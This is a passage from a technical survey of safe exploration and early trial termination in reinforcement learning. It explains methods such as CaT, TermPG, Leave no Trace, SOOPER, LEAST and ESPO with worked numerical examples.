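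In an independent test, *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) used the ET-MDP approach to train a simulated four-legged robot under more than 60 constraints on such things as joint torque, foot impact and posture. The approach earned a reward of 0. Chane-Sane and colleagues explain that a learner in a region of violation is always stopped at once, so it gets no information about how to get out. The test used a different algorithm, PPO, so the result is stronger evidence against stopping at every violation than against the context model.

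### Stopping with a probability

Chane-Sane and colleagues' own method replaces the certain stop with a probability that grows with the size of the violation:

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^{+}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess. The cap $p_i^{\max}$ is 1 for constraints that the robot must never break, such as not hitting its knees on anything. For the others, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

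Suppose the largest recent excess torque is 4 units, the robot exceeds the limit by 2, and the cap is 0.25. Then $\delta$ is 0.125, and the learner counts the reward for this step and all later ones at 87.5 per cent of its value. If the same excess continues for ten steps, the reward at the tenth counts at only 26 per cent. A smaller excess reduces the reward by less, so the learner can find out which changes make its behaviour safer.

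On flat ground this method earned a reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 593 and 8 per cent for a constrained algorithm from earlier work. A real robot using the trained policy then went up stairs and over a high platform.

When the simulated robot breaks a constraint of this kind, however, it keeps moving, and the algorithm only reduces the reward it gives the learner for what follows. This works well for producing a careful policy in a simulator, but it would not protect a real robot during training. The final policy may also break constraints to gain reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which uses the same technique, notes that the best policy will generally commit some small violations when the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination.

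Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out which constrained problem such methods solve. The methods constrain the probability of surviving to a random moment, not the total cost. Policies with similar survival probabilities can have very different average costs. Suppose a total cost of $c$ leaves a survival probability of $e^{-c}$, and two policies each have no cost in nine trials out of ten. In the tenth, one has a cost of 10 and the other a cost of 1,000. Both survive about 90 per cent of the time, but their average costs are 1 and 100. Milosevic and colleagues argue that survival is the right measure for limits that apply at every moment, such as those on muscle and joint strain. For fuel or total exposure, the designer still has to add up the costs.

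### An overseer with hidden reasons

So far the designer has written the stopping rule. A passenger who takes the wheel of a self-driving car may give no reason at all. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, assume that the overseer keeps a private tally of costs and becomes more likely to stop the trial as it grows. At step $h$ the probability of a stop is

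$$\rho_h=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_h-b)}},\qquad C_h=c_1+\dots+c_h$$

where the bias $b$ is the tally at which a stop is as likely as not. If $b$ is 5, a tally of 3 gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 0.12, and a tally of 7 gives about 0.88. These are probabilities for a single step. If the tally stays at 3 for ten steps, the overseer stops the trial with a probability of about 72 per cent. Costs can also be negative, so a stretch of good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

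The learner sees only whether the overseer stopped it. To infer the costs, it looks for values that make its record of stops as likely as possible, by maximising

$$\sum_{\text{steps without a stop}}\log(1-\rho_h)\;+\sum_{\text{stops}}\log\rho_h\;-\;\lambda\lVert c\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the estimated costs from growing larger than the evidence requires. Steps without a stop are also evidence. For example, if the car has changed lanes many times and the passenger has never objected, changing lanes probably has a low cost.

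Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a bound on the error in each estimated cost. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many visits halve it. It is much weaker if the overseer almost always or almost never intervenes. With a bias of 5, raising the tally from 5 to 6 raises the probability of a stop from 0.5 to 0.73, which the learner can detect fairly soon. Raising the tally from 0 to 1 raises the probability only from 0.007 to 0.018, so the learner gets little information from a patient overseer.

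Their practical algorithm, TermPG, trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and adds the estimated tally to the learner's description of its state. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* proves in an appendix that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the true tally. TermPG also discounts future reward by the probability that the trial will continue, so at a tally of 7 later rewards count for only about 12 per cent of their full value. It uses the lowest of the three cost estimates, which is optimistic in the same sense as McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC, because the learner tends to assume that the overseer won't mind an unfamiliar action until it has evidence otherwise from stopped trials.

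Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in a driving game where the car earns reward by overtaking. In one version, coins on the road stood for things the passenger secretly disliked. TermPG scored 8.7, a standard learner scored 5.3, and one with a fixed penalty for being stopped scored 5.9. For another version, five people watched recorded driving and marked where they would have stopped the car because of "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a model on these 512 stops and used it as the passenger. TermPG scored 8.3, and a variant that also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward scored 11.8. The best of the other methods scored 7.4.

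These scores are rewards for overtaking and don't measure how often the passenger had to intervene. A learner must provoke some interventions before it can infer anything from them.

The learner also picks up the overseer's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* gives the example of a passenger who mistakes safe driving for dangerous driving and stops the car. The opposite error is worse, since a danger the passenger doesn't notice adds nothing to the tally, and the learner will treat it as acceptable. Tennenholtz and colleagues also warn about biased preferences and people who deliberately mislead the learner.

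### Stopping before the harm

Ending a trial when a violation occurs does not prevent that violation. With a limit of zero, the wheeled robot's trial ends when the robot goes over the edge, so it cannot fall twice in one trial, but it can fall again in the next. Because stopped trials are short, the learner also fits more of them into the same amount of experience. A thousand steps is enough for one full 1,000-step trial, or for twenty trials that each end in a violation after 50 steps. In the mazes, Sun and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, enough for at least 3,125 trials, any of which could have ended in lava.

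To stop the robot in time, the designer has to assign the cost to an event before the fall. For example, entering any square next to the stairwell could count as a violation. The trial then ends before the robot falls, provided it can brake within one square. But this rules out the short route, and the designer has to know where the stairwell is.

A human overseer doesn't need a map and may see that the robot is approaching a stairwell. But in Tennenholtz and colleagues' model, an overseer with a tally of 3 and a bias of 5 still has a 0.88 probability of letting the robot continue at each step. Even if the overseer stops the trial in time, the robot is left next to the stairwell, and something has to move it away.

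## What must happen after a trial is abandoned?

Abandoning a trial is safe only if there is still a way to get the learner back to a safe state when it gives up. In a simulator, a program can put the learner back at the start. A wheeled robot beside a stairwell can stand still until someone fetches it. A helicopter in flight can do neither, because it falls if its controller stops.

Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time practises steering only at heights from which it would land safely if he shut it off. They wanted a rule that would make a program equally cautious.

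### The chance of getting home

Their rule applies to a whole plan of exploration, the outbound policy $\pi_o$. The learner may follow it only if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o,P}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home}\mid S_T,\pi_r,P)\big]\;\ge\;\delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the learner's belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work, and $P$ is one of those ways. The learner is recalled at a random time $T$, and $S_T$ is its state at that time. The designer chooses the safety level $\delta$.

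The robot must use the same return policy in all the possible worlds. Suppose the wheeled robot could enter a hallway with two exits. One leads home and the other leads over a drop, but the robot can't tell which. A route home exists in both worlds, but any route the robot picks works in only one of them, so the robot's chance of returning is 0.5.

Averaging the possible worlds into one model would also be a mistake. Suppose a ramp is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the averaged model each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually, when in reality it has a 50 per cent chance of never getting up.

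A list of safe squares isn't enough either, because safety depends on how often the learner visits them. A patch of floor with a 1 per cent risk per crossing is fairly safe to cross once, but a robot that crosses it 50 times has a 39 per cent chance of an accident.

### Why the exact problem is intractable

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard puzzle consisting of a list of conditions. Each condition holds if at least one of three statements is true. The same statements recur in different conditions, sometimes negated, and the task is to decide whether each statement can be set to true or false so that every condition holds.

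The proof turns the puzzle into a corridor with a row of three gates for each condition. A gate is open if its statement is true. The agent steps from home to the far end of the corridor and waits there to be recalled, without knowing which statements are true. To return, it needs an open gate in every row, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 100 statements, there are about $10^{30}$ possible combinations of true and false.

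Moldovan and Abbeel's practical algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check. It calculates the chance of return in the averaged model, then subtracts a penalty for every move with an uncertain result. If a move either always works or never does, and the probability that it works is $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$ per attempt. For the ramp this is 0.5, and in the averaged model the ramp takes two attempts on average, so the calculated chance of return falls from 1 to 0. Half the penalty would have given the true chance, 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found the penalty about twice as large as necessary in their grid worlds. The algorithm first works out the best way home from every state, then picks the most informative outbound plan that meets the stricter condition. It repeats both calculations after every step.

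The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but could climb only gentle ones, so it could enter a crater and be unable to get out. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return ($\delta$) | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
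| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the averaged model without the charge also got stuck. Caution can therefore make exploration more productive as well as safer in a world with traps.

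However, the safety level $\delta$ applies to each plan rather than to the whole expedition, because the algorithm treats the rover's current square as home each time it plans. If ten plans in a row each carried the full permitted 2 per cent risk of not getting back, the chance of getting back from all of them would be about 82 per cent. The method is also slow. At 5.9 seconds a step, 15,000 steps take about a day on a map of only 5,000 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes the calculation as demanding even for small state spaces.

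### Learning to undo

A learner can practise returning to where it started instead of calculating how to do it. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* gets a reward for bringing the learner back to roughly its starting state. The two policies alternate, so a person doesn't have to set up every trial.

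The reset policy's estimated value also acts as an alarm. Before the learner carries out an action $a$ that the forward policy has proposed, the program checks whether

$$Q_{reset}(s,a)>Q_{min}$$

If an action's $Q_{reset}$ is below $Q_{min}$, the learner doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes control. When the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, $Q_{reset}$ is the estimated probability of getting back. With $Q_{min}$ at 0.4, the robot abandons the trial as soon as its next move would leave it with an estimated chance of return below 40 per cent.

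The forward policy can explore a larger area as the reset policy gets better. In the work of Oudeyer and colleagues, the area a robot explored grew as it got better at reaching goals, but the ability to return is a much better reason to go further. In a peg-insertion task, for example, the forward policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the reset policy put it back. At first, the trials that the alarm cut short ended close to the hole, but they ended further and further away as the reset policy improved.

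A single network's estimate of the chance of return is unreliable in states it wasn't trained on, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several networks, usually 20, and compared their estimates. Suppose five networks give estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and $Q_{min}$ is 0.4. A pessimistic rule abandons the trial because one estimate is below $Q_{min}$. A rule based on the average (0.66) lets it continue, and so does an optimistic rule, which abandons the trial only if all five estimates are below $Q_{min}$. In a small grid world, only the optimistic learner explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task when $Q_{min}$ was high. In tasks with simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference, and the number of networks mattered more. On one task, a learner with a single network never learned the task and still needed many rescues.

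### Fewer manual resets

If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the program calls for a *hard reset*, in which a person would have to restore the scene. In Eysenbach and colleagues' grid world experiment, raising $Q_{min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training.

They also tested a simulated arm that pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, and a simulated runner on a 14-metre cliff. The arm learned somewhat more slowly than with the usual training procedure but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. The runner needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a substantially higher reward, because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

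These comparisons overstate the method's safety benefit. The usual procedure includes a hard reset after every trial, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so avoiding some of those resets is only a convenience. The tests of the threshold are better evidence about safety because they change only the alarm's sensitivity. On the puck task, raising $Q_{min}$ to 80 (on a scale from 0 to 100) gave nearly the same reward with 33 per cent fewer hard resets.

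As with intrinsic fear, the learner must enter a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid that state, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach. All the experiments were in simulation, and on a real robot even recognising whether a reset has succeeded would be harder.

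### A teacher with several ways to step in

Designers often have some means of rescue before training starts, such as a controller that keeps a drone from stalling. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) give a program called the teacher a library of these rescue methods, which they call reset controllers. Each has a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner, called the student, when it enters one of them. Turchetta and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, where a parent may use training wheels at first and later stay close enough to catch the child.

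They prove that the student never reaches a forbidden state if trigger states surround all the forbidden ones. For the wheeled robot, the squares around the stairwell would have to trigger a rescue controller that always works. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task, but the designer has to know where to put the triggers.

A student could also come to rely on rescues, so Turchetta and colleagues limit how many it may cause. If the expected numbers of rescues and failures add up to no more than the original task's failure limit, the learned policy is also acceptable without the teacher.

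Where the student ends up after a rescue affects what it learns. In a game of crossing a frozen lake with holes, a *soft reset* put the student back where it had been one step earlier, and a *hard reset* sent it back to the start. Students who had only hard resets didn't explore enough to find the goal. Students who had only soft resets found it but then stopped improving, because in training they could recover from mistakes that carry a penalty in the real game. The best schedule began with soft resets and changed to hard ones. The teacher found it by trying different schedules on 30 earlier students.

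In a second game, students had to land a spacecraft on rugged ground they couldn't sense. The teacher could catch them at the edge of either a narrow or a wide funnel above the landing pad.

| Training | Failures during training (average per student) | Successful landings afterwards | Failed landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
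| Schedule chosen by the teacher | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |

The teacher reduced failures in training from over a thousand to fewer than two, with little loss of final skill. But students trained on its schedule still failed 10.5 per cent of their landings once the teacher was removed. At that rate, a student would fail as many times in about 15 unsupervised landings as in all its training. Each rescue also set the spacecraft's speed to zero instantly, which no real controller could do.

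### Falling back on a cautious policy

A fallback policy only has to carry on safely from wherever the learner is; it doesn't have to take the learner home. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* starts from a *prior policy*, which does the task cautiously but not very well. A designer can train one in an imperfect simulator or from recorded data. The algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learner depart from the prior policy as long as the prior policy could still finish the trial within the cost limit.

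During each real trial, SOOPER keeps a running total of the costs so far. Before each action it computes

$$\Phi=\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau+\gamma^{t}Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

The sum is the cost already incurred. $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the learner takes action $a_t$ now and the prior policy acts from then on. If $\Phi$ is below the limit $d$, the learner takes its action. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

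Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible. The learner proposes a move after which the prior policy would incur at most another 5. The total is 9, so the robot makes the move. If the estimate were 7, the total would be 11 and the prior policy would take over. Because the check applies to one action at a time, the learner can reach places that the prior policy would never visit, provided the prior policy could keep the total cost within the limit from there.

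Like ActSafe, SOOPER pessimistically adds a multiple of its model's margin of error to the cost. The multiple required by the theory contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. At first, therefore, even small margins of error add a lot to the cost, and the prior policy often takes over. It takes over less often as the margins shrink.

### Ending trials inside a learned simulator

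SOOPER trains the exploring policy in a simulator learned from all its real trials, where the policy can behave dangerously without doing damage. A simulated trial ends when the prior policy would have taken over in reality, and the exploring policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would go on to collect.

With this approach, the designer does not have to guess the terminal reward for a trial that breaks the cost limit, as the method of Sun and colleagues requires. Suppose the wheeled robot, for which the wall route scores 70 and the short route 82, sets out on the short route, and the total $\Phi$ reaches the limit after six moves. Under the prior policy, the robot would turn round and go by the wall, which takes another 34 moves and earns 66. The simulated trial ends with that 66 as its terminal reward, and subtracting the six moves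 already made gives a total of 60. This is less than 70, so the robot does better to take the wall route from the start. Once it knows the floor near the stairwell well enough to get past without a switch to the prior policy, the short route scores 82 and becomes the better choice.

To encourage the learner to gather that knowledge, SOOPER rewards it for going where its model is uncertain, as ActSafe does. But SOOPER's learner also pursues the task at the same time, so it doesn't spend whole trials only exploring.

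### What the theorem promises

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, SOOPER stays within the cost limit in every trial, including the first. Like ActSafe's guarantee, it limits only expected cost and relies on smooth changes and trustworthy margins of error. It also assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that the prior policy meets the limit in every world that the initial model allows.

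A second theorem limits total regret, the reward lost relative to the best permitted policy. Over $N$ trials, it grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the world. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, running a hundred times as many trials would raise this bound only tenfold. In practice $\Gamma$ grows too, so the bound rises faster. The theorem for ActSafe applies only to the final policy and doesn't limit how poorly earlier policies perform.

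The experiments again used disagreement between neural networks as the margin of error, so the safety guarantee depends on how accurate that measure is. On five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with a prior policy from a simulator with slightly wrong physics, then continued learning with the correct physics. It stayed within the limit throughout on all five, and no other algorithm that did so earned clearly more reward. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps.

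The most persuasive test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controls ran 60 times a second and responded with a delay. In five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy and kept the average cost within the limit throughout. Such evidence from a physical machine that learned while at risk is rare. But the average could stay within the limit despite a few collisions, and a small car that clips a tyre can usually keep driving.

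### A safety policy trained in advance

SOOPER improves its estimate of danger while it explores. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) have the agent learn about danger before it explores. They train a safety policy in simulation for 2 million steps or more, starting it in every kind of situation, and then freeze it. A second policy learns to reach chosen goals, and the safety policy takes over when necessary.

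The paper uses two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone, in which doing nothing leads to failure. In some states of these tasks, no action can prevent failure. According to the paper, some other methods assume an emergency stop, which neither the cart nor the drone has.

The *critic*, the network that estimates values for the safety policy, predicts how many steps that policy would need to bring the system back to a stable region. It predicts a range of outcomes, and the program uses the average of the worst 10 per cent. The critic also estimates how close the system would come to failure during the recovery, using a signal that the designer must supply. If that margin is too small, the program treats the situation as dangerous even if the recovery would be quick.

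On the cart, the safety policy took over when recovery would need more than 70 steps, and gave control back when the other policy's proposed action would leave recovery within 30. The gap between the thresholds keeps control from switching at every step. With both thresholds at 30, there were no failures in any run, but the cart reached few of its goals. It reached more with both at 70, but failed far more often. The drone behaved in the opposite way and was safest with equal thresholds, so settings that work on one machine may not work on another.

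With the best settings, the cart failed at most 27 times in half a million steps and the drone at most 7 times in a million. Some runs had no failures. An ordinary learner failed hundreds of times, but it reached 98 per cent of its goals on the cart. The safer learner reached only about 70 per cent, partly because some goals lay close to the end of the track. The failure counts exclude pre-training, when failures happened only in simulation.

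### When the critic is wrong

The failures on the cart all happened while the safety policy was in control. The program had detected the danger, but too late for the safety policy to recover. In the failed trial that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues show as typical, the critic's networks gave widely differing estimates before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in such states. The number of failures depended heavily on the quality of pre-training. With one of four safety policies, the cart never failed in three runs, but with another it failed more than 25 times in the worst run.

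| Method | What it needs beforehand | If it misses a danger | If it is too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated chance of return | Probabilities for all the ways the world might work | The learner may be stuck for good | The learner stays where it is |
| Learned reset policy | A reward for being back at the start, and someone to carry out rescues | A person has to step in, and the critic learns from the failure | Trials end early until the reset policy improves |
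| Teacher with reset controllers | Working controllers and well-placed triggers | The student fails, and the triggers stay as they were | The student sees too little of the task |
| Prior policy with cost tracking | A cautious policy and a model with reliable margins of error | The prior policy takes over too late, and costs can exceed the limit | The prior policy acts more often, and reward is lost |
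| Pre-trained safety policy | A simulator and a signal of distance from failure | The same mistake can recur, because the critic is frozen | Some goals stay out of reach |

A fallback policy has a harder task during exploration than when it acts alone. A cautious policy acting alone stays in situations it knows, so tests there are weak evidence of what it can do elsewhere. During exploration, it has to take over in unfamiliar states when things are already going wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policy regularly practices from such states because it starts wherever the forward policy stopped. SOOPER updates its estimates with data from every real trial. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest two remedies for their own method: switching earlier when the networks disagree, and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

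Handovers are also most frequent at the start. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues note that the safety policy chooses most of the actions in early trials, because the exploring policy is still close to random. If each handover succeeds 99 times in 100, a learner that needs 200 of them has only about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding an accident.

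## When should a trial be stopped because it is going badly?

Many trials fail without becoming dangerous. The wheeled robot may drive back and forth behind a sofa for its last 200 moves. It incurs no costs there, so a rule that ends trials when costs pass a limit will not stop it. If the learner could detect early that such a trial was hopeless, it could use those moves for a fresh attempt.

Most learning programs run every trial to its normal end or its time limit. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the sunk cost fallacy, people's tendency to carry on with something because of what they have already put into it, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The comparison is loose, since an ordinary learner doesn't weigh up past effort and has no way to stop. But pointless steps do waste training time, and they crowd the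 store of past steps from which the learner trains.

### Comparing a trial with recent ones

Liu and colleagues' method, LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), keeps a table of estimated values, with a row for each recent trial (150 to 250 rows at first) and a column for each step. At step $i$ of a new trial, its basic threshold is the median of column $i$, written $\varepsilon_i$. LEAST uses the median because a few extreme estimates would distort an average. Each step needs its own threshold because estimated values change during a trial. For example, a robot two moves from the door has a higher estimated value than one that has just set off.

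A trial with poor prospects may still be worth continuing if the learner has a lot to learn from it. LEAST therefore keeps a second table, of what Liu and colleagues call gradients. In their pseudocode, the gradient is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the estimated value of an action and a better-informed figure, which is the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. A large gap suggests that the learner doesn't yet understand this part of the world. From the current gradient $G_i$, LEAST computes a weight

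$$\omega_i=\frac{\text{median gradient at step } i}{G_i}$$

and stops the trial if the current estimate $\hat{Q}_i$ is too low:

$$\hat{Q}_i<\omega_i\,\varepsilon_i\;\text{ when }\varepsilon_i\ge 0,\qquad \hat{Q}_i<\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\omega_i}\;\text{ when }\varepsilon_i<0$$

Suppose the median value at some step is 10 and the median gradient is 2. If the current gradient is 4, the weight is 2/4, or 0.5, and the threshold drops to 5. If the current gradient is 1, the weight is 2 and the threshold rises to 20. A trial with an estimated value of 8 would continue in the first case and stop in the second. The table also shows both cases for a median value of −10.

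| Median value | Current gradient | Weight | Threshold | Estimated value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 (unfamiliar) | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | Continue |
| 10 | 1 (familiar) | 2 | 20 | 8 | Stop |
| −10 | 4 (unfamiliar) | 0.5 | −20 | −12 | Continue |
| −10 | 1 (familiar) | 2 | −5 | −12 | Stop |

Negative values need a separate formula because multiplying −10 by 0.5 gives −5, which would make the rule stricter when it should be more lenient.

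A threshold of 20 is strict, since it would stop a familiar trial even if its estimated value were 15, well above the median. Liu and colleagues soften the rule by multiplying the weight by a further constant, usually 0.5, which would turn the thresholds of 5 and 20 into 2.5 and 10. Without this constant, a trial with a typical gradient would stop whenever its estimate fell below the median, as about half of recent trials do at any given step. They also keep the threshold between the lowest and highest values recorded for that step.

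A stopped trial leaves the rest of its row empty. LEAST fills the empty entries with low values taken from the later columns. Otherwise, the later thresholds would depend only on the trials that lasted that long, and would tend to rise.

The rule also has to start late enough for the estimates to be reliable. With the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the final score averaged about 5,490 when LEAST began after 250,000 steps and 6,840 when it began after 750,000. Starting with only 50 trials in the table instead of 250 reduced the score to about 4,720 and made it vary much more between runs.

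### What LEAST gained

Liu and colleagues first tested LEAST by adding it to a standard algorithm called SAC in three mazes with long dead ends. The mazes had the same layout but different lengths. As the maze got longer, the score of SAC alone fell to about 60 out of 100, while the score with LEAST hardly changed. By the end of training, SAC alone still finished many trials in dead ends, while SAC with LEAST mostly reached the target.

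With LEAST, the learner stored far fewer steps that had both a low value and a small error, which would have taught it little. The share of steps with a low value and a large error stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues list this unchanged share as something to improve, but it follows from the stopping rule, because a large error lowers the threshold and keeps the trial going.

They then added LEAST to three algorithms on four movement tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It sped up learning and raised the final score with all three, most clearly for the Ant and a two-legged walker. On one running task, the algorithm TD3 learned more slowly at first with LEAST but finished with a higher score. Scores also varied more from run to run, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

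Liu and colleagues added LEAST to an algorithm called DrQv2 on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the learner had to work from camera images. The combination converged about 30 per cent faster on one of the tasks. Its overall results were better than those of two rival methods that improve how the learner processes images, and close to those of a third. Most of these comparisons used five runs per method.

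### More noise after frequent stops

Abandoning a trial doesn't change the policy, so the learner may head straight back into the same dead end. When many recent trials have stopped early, LEAST therefore adds more random noise to the learner's actions. The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma=\max\left(\frac{\bar\sigma}{1+e^{-\tau\beta+\mu}},\;\sigma^{*}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the share of recent trials (50 in the tests) that stopped before a chosen step, $\sigma^{*}$ is the ordinary noise, $\bar\sigma$ is a ceiling, and $\tau$ and $\mu$ are constants. With invented constants of $\tau=6$ and $\mu=3$, ordinary noise of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.3, the noise stays at 0.1 when no trials stop early. It rises to 0.15 when half of them do, and to about 0.29 when all of them do. For TD3, whose ordinary noise was 0.1, ceilings of 0.25 to 0.35 worked best, so the learner's movements could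 become about three times as noisy.

In a maze, adding noise to the learner's actions after abandoned trials helps it stop repeating behavior that doesn't work. But the wheeled robot would get the same extra noise everywhere, so if it kept abandoning trials behind the sofa, its steering would also become more erratic on the ten squares beside the stairwell, where it could fall.

### Giving up too soon

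Any rule of this kind will sometimes abandon a trial that would have succeeded, which is called a *termination error*. Kuang and Leung (2019), in *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how often a simple rule makes the equivalent mistake over a series of trials. Suppose someone tries out a new route to work. Some journeys go well and others badly, in random order, and over the whole series the good ones would outnumber the bad by $k$ to 1, with $k$ greater than 1. The traveller drops the route as soon as the bad journeys so far equal or outnumber the good ones. The probability of wrongly dropping it is

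$$p=\frac{2}{k+1}$$

The smallest example has two good journeys and one bad one, which can come in three orders. If the bad journey comes first, the traveller gives up at once. If it comes second, the traveller has had one good journey and one bad, and also gives up. The traveller keeps the route only if the bad journey comes last, so the error is 2/3, which matches the formula for $k=2$.

The general proof relies on a symmetry. A fraction $1/(k+1)$ of all possible orders begin with a bad journey, and in these the traveller gives up immediately. Other orders begin with a good journey but later reach a tie. Swapping good and bad in every journey up to the first tie turns each of these into an order that begins with a bad journey and has the same totals. The swap also works in reverse, because a series that begins with a bad journey must reach a tie at some point if the good journeys outnumber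 the bad ones overall. The two groups are therefore the same size, and the error is $2/(k+1)$.

This error is surprisingly large. A route with four good journeys for every bad one is dropped 40 per cent of the time, and a route with nine good journeys for every bad one is still dropped 20 per cent of the time. Kuang and Leung's simulations agree closely with the formula, which gives an error above zero for every finite $k$.

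Kuang and Leung also consider a more lenient rule, which ignores a bad first journey and starts counting from the second. With 80 good journeys and 20 bad, they give its error as 38.4 per cent, hardly better than the first rule's 40. But their calculation covers only the series that begin with a bad journey, all of which the first rule would have cut short. Over all series, the lenient rule's error is about 28 per cent.

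The formula assumes that good and bad results come in random order, but within a single trial they usually don't. A robot that has taken a wrong turn tends to get a run of bad steps, so early signs of failure are more informative than in Kuang and Leung's model. Their analysis also leaves out the opposite mistake of persisting too long, which becomes more common when the stopping rule waits longer before ending a trial.

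A learner can't discover its own termination errors, because it never sees how the abandoned trials would have ended. To count these errors, researchers have to let some trials continue past the point where the learner would have stopped them. Liu and colleagues report scores and learning speed but not termination errors. Some researchers who stop language models early have measured them.

### Signs that a language model is on the wrong track

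A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When researchers train a model to reason by reinforcement learning, it attempts a problem and often gets a reward only at the end, for instance when a program checks the answer. Each attempt, called a *rollout*, can be thousands of tokens long. In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (September 2026), Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues cite measurements in which producing rollouts took from 70 to over 90 per cent of the time of a training step. In their own tests it took 49 to 58 per cent. If a model makes a fatal mistake in the first few lines of a proof, the computation after that is wasted.

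Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, look for trouble in the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. At each step they compute a "regret", which here has nothing to do with reward lost relative to the best policy:

$$g_t=\max_a\log\pi(a\mid s_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The first term is for the model's favourite token and the second for the token it drew at random. If the favourite has a probability of 0.6 and the model draws a token with a probability of 0.06, the regret is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If it draws the favourite, the regret is 0. ESPO rescales these numbers using their recent average and spread, and keeps a running average $z_t$ in which each new token has a weight of 0.1. It stops the rollout when

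$$z_t>\beta\cdot\max\big(V(s_t),\,0.2\big)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is a second network's estimate of the reward still to come. With $\beta=1$, a promising rollout with a value of 0.8 may stray until $z_t$ reaches 0.8, but one with a value of 0.1 stops at 0.2. The algorithm adjusts $\beta$ so that about a quarter of rollouts stop early. Each of those gets a reward of −1, which helps the learner connect the failure with the tokens just before the stop. As with LEAST, the rule stays off at first, until the value estimates have settled down.

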